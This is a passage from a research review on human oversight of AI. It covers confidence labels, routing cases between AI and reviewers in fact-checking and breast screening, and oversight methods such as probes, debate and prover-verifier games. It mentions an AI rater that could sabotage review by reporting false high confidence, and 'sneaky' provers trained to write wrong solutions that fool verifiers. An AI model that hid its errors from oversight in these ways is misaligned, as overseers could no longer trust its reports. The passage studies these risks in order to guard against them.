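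On eight of the 20 puzzles, the confidence label matched the accuracy of the AI's advice, with high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones. The label was reversed on seven puzzles and medium on the other five. The AI's help raised accuracy by 20 points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with reversed labels.

In the experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, the labels called "calibrated" were always right and the ones called "miscalibrated" were always wrong. In the usual sense of the word, a calibrated score of 80% is still wrong one time in five. The same people saw both kinds of label mixed together, and over the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label was right on eight and wrong on seven, barely better than chance. The experiment therefore shows that people who can't tell whether a label is right believe it anyway, and how much worse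 they do when it is wrong. It doesn't compare a good scoring system with a bad one. Some of the 18-point gap may also come from the puzzles themselves, because every participant saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order.

Misleading labels led people to accept more wrong advice and reject more right advice. When people started with a right answer and the AI's was wrong, they switched 0.14 times as often as they kept their own answer with fitting labels, and 0.46 times as often with misleading ones. When they started with a wrong answer and got right advice, they rejected it 0.54 times as often as they accepted it with fitting labels, and 6.29 times as often with misleading ones. Underreliance was therefore the bigger problem, as labels of low confidence led people to reject good advice. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved only about a quarter of the puzzles,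 so there were few right answers that bad advice could change. With more capable people, false confidence might cause more of the errors.

Users may not notice that a score has gone wrong. On a four-point scale, participants rated the AI's help at 2.21 when the label was accurate and 2.09 when it misled them. Their ratings differed much more between high-confidence advice (2.48) and low-confidence advice (1.87). An organisation that judged its scores by user satisfaction would mostly learn that people like confident advice. It would have to check the scores against cases with known answers to find out whether they were still accurate.

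### What the pooled experiments can and cannot rule out

In a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams of people and AI performed worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, in standard deviations) but better than people alone (g = 0.64). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered far more. The team outperformed both people and the AI working alone by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy on different tasks.

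| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's account of why confidence scores didn't help their participants.

The null result for explanations and confidence is weaker evidence than it looks, because results varied so much between experiments. About 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better partner came from something other than sampling error. The 95% confidence interval around −0.23 runs from −0.39 to −0.07, which implies that the results of single experiments had a standard deviation of about 0.8. If half the experiments used explanations and half didn't, the averages of the two halves would have to differ by about 0.3 before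 chance became an unlikely cause. Explanations could therefore have closed the whole 0.23 gap between the teams and the better partner without producing a significant result.

The average effect of explanations could also be zero if some help and others hurt, even though the choice of explanation would matter a lot. Heatmaps helped factory workers find defects, for example, while written arguments led people to accept false claims. Vaccaro and colleagues expect the effect of explanations to depend on factors such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to detect this.

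Comparisons between experiments also mix the effect of an explanation with the effects of other differences between the experiments. For instance, researchers may add explanations mainly to tasks that people find hard, and the difficulty could hide a benefit. Experiments that randomly assign people to see an explanation or not avoid this problem, so they deserve more weight, even though most are small.

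The meta-analysis makes it unlikely that explanations or confidence scores help much on every kind of task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on either and more on how people and AI divide the work. That is sensible advice for improving human-AI teams in general, but it is less relevant to a task where an explanation makes errors easy to see.

### From the model's confidence to an outside score

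None of these side-by-side experiments compared an explanation with a true external trust score. Most used the model's own probability as the score. Fregosi and colleagues wrote their labels themselves, knowing the right answers, but presented them as the AI's confidence. The recall figures in *Why not both?* came from labelled data, but they were the same for every prediction of a given class, so they couldn't identify a doubtful case. The trials of conformal sets used outside data but had no group that saw explanations.

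Some of the findings probably apply to external scores too. People followed a simple number more closely than a chart of feature weights, and they followed it even when it was misleading. There is no obvious reason for that to depend on how the number was calculated. People might still give more weight to a score described as an independent check, even if it was no more accurate.

The main uncertainty is which errors an external score would flag. A model's confidence is lowest on ambiguous cases, where people often struggle too. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to each of 100 predictions and is wrong on five, so its confidence can't help a reviewer find the errors. If an external score based on similar past cases flags ten predictions, including four of the errors, the model is right on six of the ten. A reviewer who gets eight of the ten right adds two correct answers. The external score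 helps because it can flag the model's confident errors, and it would help more if those errors were easy for a person to see.

High-confidence errors were uncommon in some of the experiments that support showing confidence. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy checked that their model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, nearly all the AI's errors came when it was less confident. A chatbot's stated confidence is often much too high, so the benefits of showing confidence may not carry over to chatbots. An external score could add more for chatbots than it would have in these experiments.

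## Should a score advise the reviewer or decide which cases the reviewer gets?

An organisation can show reviewers a trust score as advice, or use it to route cases, letting the AI's answer stand in some and having a person decide the others. Advice helps only if reviewers give it the right weight, which routing doesn't require.

### The routing rule

Let a(s) be the AI's accuracy on cases with the score *s*, and h(s) a reviewer's accuracy on the same cases. To get the most right answers, an organisation should send a case to the reviewer when

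h(s) > a(s).

If reviewing is expensive, the difference also has to be large enough to justify the cost. Compared with letting the AI decide everything, the gain in accuracy is

(share of cases sent to the reviewer) × (reviewer's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases).

A reviewer who is 10 points more accurate than the AI on 15% of cases adds 1.5 points overall.

The cases with the lowest scores aren't always the ones to send to the reviewer, because people may struggle with the same cases as the AI. Suppose an AI is right on 60% of blurred scans and 80% of scans that show an implant, while a doctor is right on 55% and 90%. A threshold on the AI's confidence would send the doctor the blurred scans first, but the doctor should get the scans with implants, because those are the ones the doctor reads more accurately than the AI.

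Learning-to-defer methods use machine learning to estimate how likely the AI and a person each are to be right on a case. They learn from past cases that record the AI's output, a person's answer and the truth. Some leave the AI unchanged and learn only which cases to hand to a person. Others train the AI and the deferral rule together, so that the AI can specialise in cases people tend to get wrong. These methods usually assume that a person's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on what help they get or which other cases they see, but two large experiments suggest that it does.

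### Fact-checking under five policies

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared advice and routing on the same task. Online participants, who could search the web, judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, had no web access and estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates on labelled statements.

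Their method depends on a function called V(x). If *x* is the AI's probability that a statement is true, V(x) is the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see *x*. Following the AI would be right at a rate of *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The best accuracy available at each probability is therefore

W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}.

If people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, one experiment that covers all values of *x* can predict how well other policies will work.

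In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements, seeing the AI's probability for every one. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, but when it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed the AI.

In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies. Under the two routing policies, the AI decided the statements it was confident about, and people decided the rest.

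| Policy | What people saw | Accuracy over all statements |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | One of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| Routing | Share of true statements among those sent to people | 74.7% |
| Routing | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

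Seeing the AI's probability made people more accurate, but they still did slightly worse than the AI alone. Both routing policies did better than the AI alone. Routing also saved time. Averaged over all statements, including those no person saw, people spent about 45 seconds per statement when they decided every statement themselves with the AI's probability, 20 seconds with routing and the probability, and 16 seconds with routing alone.

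Once the AI had decided the confident cases, showing people its probability on the rest raised accuracy over all statements by only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The estimates make an overall gain of more than about one point unlikely. The statements left to people had probabilities between about a third and two-thirds, and V(x) is nearly flat in that range. Someone who is about to look a statement up gains little from knowing whether the AI gives it a 45% or a 60% chance of being true.

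Where the law or an organisation's rules require a person to make every decision, the score is still worth showing. A rough score is enough, since people did as well with three possible values as with the full range.

### Why people did worse than a confident AI

When participants saw an 81% probability that a statement was true, they judged it correctly about 78% of the time, while always answering "true" would have been right 81% of the time. When they saw a 24% probability, they were right about 73% of the time, while always answering "false" would have been right 76% of the time.

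They could have made this mistake by trusting the AI too little or themselves too much. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false and 16% of those they rated as certainly true. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how participants combined their own research with the AI's probability. In this model, correcting participants' overconfidence in their own research would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would raise it by only 0.1. An earlier study, which Agarwal and Moehring worked on, found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but weren't overconfident. Training that encourages people to trust the AI might therefore help some professionals but do little for amateurs.

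People also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated as 50% likely to be true. This seems to have done little harm to their judgment, except on statements the AI rated as probably false.

A designer might try to make people follow the AI by exaggerating its confidence, for example by displaying 100% for every probability above 75%. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that accuracy would then be 74.7% if people believed the displayed numbers. Once people learned what the numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% that people achieved with unaltered probabilities in the first stage.

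### The same task with a stronger AI

In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. They combined V(x) from the first stage with Sol's calibrated probabilities for 5,000 of the statements, without running a new experiment with people.

| Estimated result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
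| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Routing, with the probability shown | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but they would add less than half a percentage point to overall accuracy. By the formula above, they would be only two or three points more accurate than the AI on those statements. Requiring people to make every decision would lower accuracy by more than three points, even if they saw Sol's probability each time.

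Even the small remaining gain is uncertain. The estimate assumes that people who see a 50% probability do equally well whichever AI produced it. But the statements Sol is still unsure about after a web search may be harder for people than those GPT-4o was unsure about. In the second stage, people who didn't see the AI's probability seemed to find the statements GPT-4o was confident about slightly easier. Also, when the researchers checked 20 cases in which Sol disagreed with the official label, they found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12, so some of Sol's counted errors weren't errors.

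### What to show people on the hard cases

A probability near 50% is almost no help to a reviewer, but an AI that is unsure of its verdict may still have found useful evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, dropped badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict.

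The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual online raters on 75.1%. Majority verdicts from several raters were right on 80.6% according to the main text, or 84.7% according to the appendix. The researchers then let the AI decide whenever its confidence was above 62%, which left 280 sentences (14.6%) for the raters. On those, the raters' majority verdicts were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. This 10.8-point advantage raised accuracy across all the sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%.

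Next, Jain and colleagues showed different parts of the fact-checker's output to separate groups of about 72 raters. The table shows three of the ten groups and covers only the 280 sentences. The last row's figure for wrong verdicts and all the values of d′ (how well raters told right verdicts from wrong ones) and c (how reluctant they were to agree) were calculated from the published averages. The group that saw none of this output could agree with the AI only by coincidence.

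| Shown to raters | Raters right when the AI was right | Raters right when the AI was wrong | Overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

Search results and quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters agree with it much more often, whether it was right or wrong. Raters also relied too much on the AI when they saw only its overall verdict and its confidence, but the verdict alone didn't cause a statistically significant increase in overreliance. A bonus for accuracy didn't reduce overreliance, although higher pay had done so in the maze experiments.

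One group saw two outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This debate caused no overreliance, but it didn't help when the AI was right. The group's overall accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of any group. The display had twice as much text as the next longest, and many raters may have ignored it.

The six-point benefit of search results and quotations is the best of nine comparisons with the unaided group, so luck may have inflated it. If none of the nine kinds of help had an effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one difference this significant would still appear about one time in five. The result is more credible because Kim and colleagues had also found that sources helped people reject wrong answers and that a written explanation undid much of the benefit.

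When raters later had search results and quotations, their majority verdicts were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy with routing to 91.3%. Some of the improvement over 89.3% probably came from practice, because the earlier figure came from the first round of ratings and this experiment was open to everyone who had taken part before. The groups in the table give a fairer comparison because they worked at about the same time. Routing to a single rater from those groups would give an overall accuracy of about 88.7% without help and 89.6% with search results and quotations.

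### Practice removed the benefit

Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, many of whom had gained experience. Unaided individual raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the unaided group in the table. Weaker raters may have left the pool, so practice may not explain the whole improvement.

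Routing still worked, and majority verdicts from unaided raters brought overall accuracy to 90.3%. Showing raters search results and quotations raised it only to 90.5% this time, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing them the full output with the AI's confidence lowered it to 88.9%. On the 280 sentences, individual raters who saw the full output and confidence were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those who worked alone. Novices had done no worse overall with this display than without help, but the more experienced raters had better judgment of their own, so they had more accuracy to lose by deferring to the AI.

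An organisation that tests a display on new staff could therefore keep using it after it starts to do harm. To avoid this, it would have to repeat the comparison as its reviewers improve, using only the cases it sends them. A display may work well across all cases because of the easy ones, where the AI's verdict is nearly always right.

### Choosing between an AI's reading and a clinician's

The fact-checking experiments chose their cases using a range of AI probabilities or a single confidence threshold. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a form of learning to defer. CoDoC is a small model, separate from the diagnostic AI, that decides whether to use the AI's reading of a scan or a clinician's.

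CoDoC's only input is the diagnostic AI's confidence score. Its training data contain the score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis for each past case. From these, it estimates how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. The developer chooses how heavily to weigh missed disease against false alarms, and CoDoC defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better under that weighting. Few past cases lie near any one score, and the set used to fit the British breast screening version had only 243 cancers among 12,169 cases, so CoDoC smooths its estimates over neighbouring scores to keep a few unusual cases from determining when it defers.

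The table gives results on mammograms from about 26,000 women in England, where two radiologists normally read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. The two CoDoC rows are for different settings.

| | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
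| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The AI alone was worse than the readers on both measures, but CoDoC could still use it to improve on their results. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false alarms than the readers and 66% less work for clinicians, though the rates in the table imply about 20% fewer false alarms. The setting that found more cancers would also give false alarms to ten more women in every 1,000 without cancer. The paper counts this false-alarm rate as no worse than the readers' because it allowed a margin of five percentage points.

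On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved the results. A deferral model can't separate two cases with the same score, even if a clinician would be right on one and wrong on the other.

These tests used clinicians' past readings, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical. Clinicians who know they are seeing only the cases an AI has passed on might read them differently. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a similar system for liver fibrosis, in which radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the AI was better at recognising early disease. The system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by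 74% to 92%.

### A trial with 106,000 women

The best evidence on routing in real use comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

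*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore doesn't show that the AI reduced interval cancers, but it does rule out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

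*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises earlier results from the same trial. With AI, radiologists had 44% less to read, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000, since interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit.

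MASAI shows that a score can safely decide how much human attention each mammogram gets. It can't show that routing works better than advice, because radiologists in the AI group also used the software to help them detect cancers, and that help could account for most of the additional cancers they found. Unlike the rule in the fact-checking experiments, the trial's rule gave extra attention to women at high risk, whether or not the AI was likely to be wrong about them, and a radiologist read every scan.

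### Where the scores came from

None of these studies used evidence from outside the AI to decide which cases the reviewer got. Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-4o's own token probabilities. They corrected these probabilities with labelled statements, but this left the ranking almost unchanged. Jain and colleagues used agreement between repeated runs of one model, which was checking sentences from an earlier version of Gemini. The model's verdicts and quotations were an outside check on those sentences, but the score reflected the model's own confidence in its verdicts. MASAI used the software's own risk score.

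CoDoC comes closest to an external trust score. Its deferral model is separate from the diagnostic AI and learns from confirmed diagnoses and clinicians' opinions, but its only information about a new case is the diagnostic AI's confidence. The studies are therefore good evidence for using a score to route cases, but they don't show how much better routing would work with an external score. An external score would most likely help with the AI's confident errors, which a rule based on the AI's own confidence never sends to a person. Alkiek and colleagues used a probe to choose which answers to withhold, but they didn't test it with human reviewers.

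### Errors that no person sees

The obvious objection to routing is that nobody checks the cases the AI decides, and these can contain many of the errors. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker made about 236 errors, about 111 of them among the 280 sentences that went to people and the other 125 among the 1,638 it decided alone. In the version that reached 91.3% accuracy, those 125 made up about three-quarters of the remaining errors.

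Sending those sentences to the same raters would have caused more errors than it fixed, because the raters were less accurate than the AI when its confidence was high. An organisation can instead have experts audit a random sample of the automated cases. A 5% sample of the 1,638 sentences would contain 82 sentences and about six errors, which is enough to notice if the error rate triples but not if it rises by a few percentage points.

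Medical screening programmes differ in how much they let an AI score decide. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports a prospective study in which radiologists read only about a third of mammograms and the AI cleared the rest. Screening found 15% more cancers, but it also called back nearly 15% more women for further tests. A study like this also has to follow the women whose scans nobody read, because the usual measure of success, the number of cancers found, leaves out any that the AI missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* analyses Norwegian data in which about 55% of interval cancers had received a score below 10. Under MASAI's rule, one radiologist would have read those scans. Some of these cancers may not have been visible yet, but a low score doesn't mean that a woman is free of cancer.

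Jain and colleagues warn that a future AI rater could try to sabotage the rating process. If the AI's own confidence decided which cases people reviewed, the AI could keep a bad verdict from them by reporting high confidence in it. A score the AI can't influence, or a random audit, would make this harder.

### Skills and thresholds that change

Routing also gives reviewers fewer cases to practise on, and most of those are hard. Jain and colleagues' raters became much better within a few rounds, which suggests that practice matters, but the study didn't follow people who worked only on low-confidence cases for months or years. They might improve faster on difficult material, or lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. Even a small loss of skill could cancel the benefit of routing. The first round of raters led the AI by 10.8 points on the 280 sentences, and if their accuracy had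 fallen by that much, routing would have gained nothing.

A better AI also shrinks the margin, and even an ordinary software update can change what a score means. In the Norwegian study, the software version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, while a newer version gave that score to 93.5%. A rule that sends every case scored 10 to a second radiologist would therefore treat some women differently after the update.

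Reviewers may also change how they judge cases in response to the routing policy. In one calculation by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI accepts every statement that it rates as more than 58% likely to be true, and people decide the rest. Past records of people judging all kinds of statements suggest that reviewers would get 61.2% of the remaining ones right. But reviewers who know that the AI has already taken the likely true statements should be readier to answer "false", and V(x) predicts that they would get 65.3% right. The experiment didn't test this policy, but the gap shows how a deferral rule fitted to old records could underestimate people's accuracy and send them too few cases.

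A change of reviewers may matter less. *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*, which describes a related system from Google, reports that the benefits held for clinicians whose readings weren't in the training data.

To keep a threshold up to date, an organisation needs to know how accurate both the AI and its reviewers are at each score. Routing leaves part of this unmeasured, because reviewers never answer the cases that the AI decides. Sending a small random share of all cases to both would supply the missing data, provided that someone later establishes the right answers. Precise estimates need many cases. In Jain and colleagues' first round, which had 280 sentences and several raters for each, the 95% confidence interval for the raters' lead over the AI still runs from roughly 3 to 18 points.

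## What can oversight use when nobody can label the right answer?

Every external trust score depends on cases with known right answers. A nearest-neighbour score compares new cases with them, conformal prediction uses them to set its threshold, and a probe learns its weights from them. An organisation that routes cases by score also needs them to measure how accurate the AI and its reviewers are.

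For some tasks, reviewers can't supply the right answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as summaries of very long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. The problem also grows as AI systems outperform the people who check them. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, for example, individual raters had about twice the error rate of the AI fact-checker. The researchers could measure this only because they had labels from a more careful group of people.

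Researchers usually study the problem using tasks that have known answers. They hide the answers from the method and use them only to measure how well it did. The results may not carry over to tasks that nobody can check.

### From easy cases to hard ones

One approach is to build a score on easy cases, which people can label, and apply it to hard ones. This works only if the pattern that separates right from wrong answers is the same in both.

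Labels for simple tasks are sometimes enough to train a probe that works on other tasks. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on a language model's activations for simple factual statements also worked on multiple-choice questions and summaries, and could filter out false answers the model had generated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that such probes transferred well between simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones, however the researchers worded the prompt. The activations did contain useful information about the harder tasks, since probes trained directly on two of them had AUROCs of about 1.0 and about 0.8. The probes trained on easy cases had apparently learned a pattern that didn't fit the hard ones, and finding the right pattern required labels for the hard task.

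Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested transfer between much less similar tasks. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, the AUROC was 0.87, which is high for a probe trained without any labelled commands. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.67. Two models are too few to show that transfer improves with size.

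They also tested methods that use no labels. One looks for a direction in the activations along which "yes" and "no" answers to the same question get confident, opposite scores. It reached 0.75 on the smaller model when half the training examples were malicious. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as is likely in practice, none of the label-free methods exceeded 0.75 on either model.

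Evidence on whether easy or hard data is better for training the model itself, rather than a trust score, is also mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes one study in which easy training data worked almost as well as hard data, and another in which the hardest examples helped most and easy ones helped very little.

An organisation needs some labelled hard cases to tell which of these results its own task resembles. It also can't rely on the score to show when a question is one the scoring method can't judge. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions, which have no right answer. A good score would be confidently high or low for the maths and close to the middle for the opinions. Several methods ranked the maths solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8, but every method that lacked labels for the task scored the opinions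 almost as confidently as the maths. The maths accounted for less than 60% of the total variance in the scores, where 50% would mean that both kinds of statement got equally extreme scores.

### Labels that record what reviewers believe

Organisations can also use reviewers' best guesses as labels. If the guesses contain only random errors, a score built on them will be noisier but can still track the truth, whereas mistakes that reviewers share do more harm.

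Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 800 are right. Reviewers label all 800 correctly and catch 140 of the 200 wrong answers, but accept the other 60 because those are well argued. A probe that tracked the truth perfectly would match 94% of the reviewers' labels, while one that tracked what reviewers find convincing would match 100%. The second probe would score higher on any test against these labels, even though it would let through all 60 errors that the reviewers missed and needed a score to catch. Similarly, a 95% conformal set calibrated on these labels has a 95% chance of containing the answer that reviewers would give, which may not be the right one.

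Doing without reviewers' labels doesn't solve this, because the model's activations also represent what people believe. In another of Canavan and colleagues' tests, each maths problem came with one right and one wrong solution, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Adding punctuation to one solution instead changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense by less than 2. With statements from a fact-checking website, nearly every method followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than the statement's accuracy, even when the model was asked about accuracy. These tests used Llama 3.1 8B, an old, small model that had no chance to reason before answering, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models.

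### A critic for a weaker judge

Oversight can use an explanation without labels if the judge can check it. Researchers hope a strong model's arguments will let a weaker judge, a person or another model, recognise right answers it could not have found alone.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critiques with AI judges. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the solver's answer and argument.

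The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong answers. The F1 score for wrong answers, for example, combines the share of wrong answers that the judge catches with the share of its "wrong" verdicts that are correct. A judge that accepts everything does badly on macro-F1 because it catches no wrong answers.

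| Solver and critic | Judge | Tasks the solver gets right | Tasks the judge gets right alone | Change in macro-F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (logic) | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 (logic) | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

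Three of the five judges became clearly more accurate, including one that could solve only an eighth of the puzzles itself. (With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points.) In those three pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same, so the critic did more than make them suspicious of every answer. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and later rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement.

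In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solution much less often after seeing a critique, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate these two causes from general differences in ability. An organisation that wants to know whether its critic is better than its judge has to test both on cases with known answers.

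People may gain less than these judges did. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in AI outputs, outperformed individual people, but that teams of people and CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

### Two models argue, a person decides

In a debate, two equally capable models defend opposite answers and a judge picks one. This is meant to make a lie harder to defend, because an opponent can expose it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their five experiments involved 507 people and covered little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the safety of "mirror life". About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic.

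In the main experiment, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, people questioned a single model that argued for one answer, which was as likely to be wrong as right. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

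The debate result is less impressive than the 16-point rise suggests. Random guesses would be right half the time, so a group that starts at 41% would improve even if the debate only confused people into guessing again. Judging by the percentages, 92 people took part, too few for the 57.6% accuracy after the debate to be clearly better than chance. This explanation fits a second group less well, because its accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after members read a debate and before they discussed the question together. Taken alone, that gain could be luck, but it can't be a drift towards 50%. Across both groups, about 61% were right after the debate, which is better than guessing.

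*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. People's accuracy rose by 6.9 points after a debate and fell by 1.3 points after advice from a single model. Debate therefore probably makes people somewhat more accurate, though they still make many errors. It may help most when people have no other way to check a claim, since Jain and colleagues' raters could search the web and gained nothing from seeing two opposing arguments.

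People's confidence after a debate also helped indicate whether their answers were correct. In Carro and colleagues' study, 74% of participants who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right. With several people's votes combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

AI judges were less reliable. When the researchers gave them no prior belief, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72% to 48% for Gemma-3-4B, a very small model. For Claude Sonnet 4 it fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. Replacing the human judge with a cheaper model could therefore remove or reverse the debate's benefit.

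### Solutions written to be checked

Developers can also train the model to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school maths problems. Their method repeats two steps:

1. Train a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. Train a larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convince it.

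The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, which makes it harder to fool. In the main runs, the verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training a prover only to get the right answer made its solutions long and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. With the helpful prover, people's accuracy and speed improved from round to round, but only to about the level they had with the untrained prover. The helpful prover was, however, better at solving the problems than the untrained one.

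Over the same rounds, people became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If most of the helpful solutions people saw were correct, both trends could be partly because people became more willing to accept a convincing solution.

Training a model to write checkable solutions also lowered its accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' model at about 60%, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone. They instead had one model solve the problem and trained a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their tests, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, while a single model trained for both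 correctness and checkability got 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

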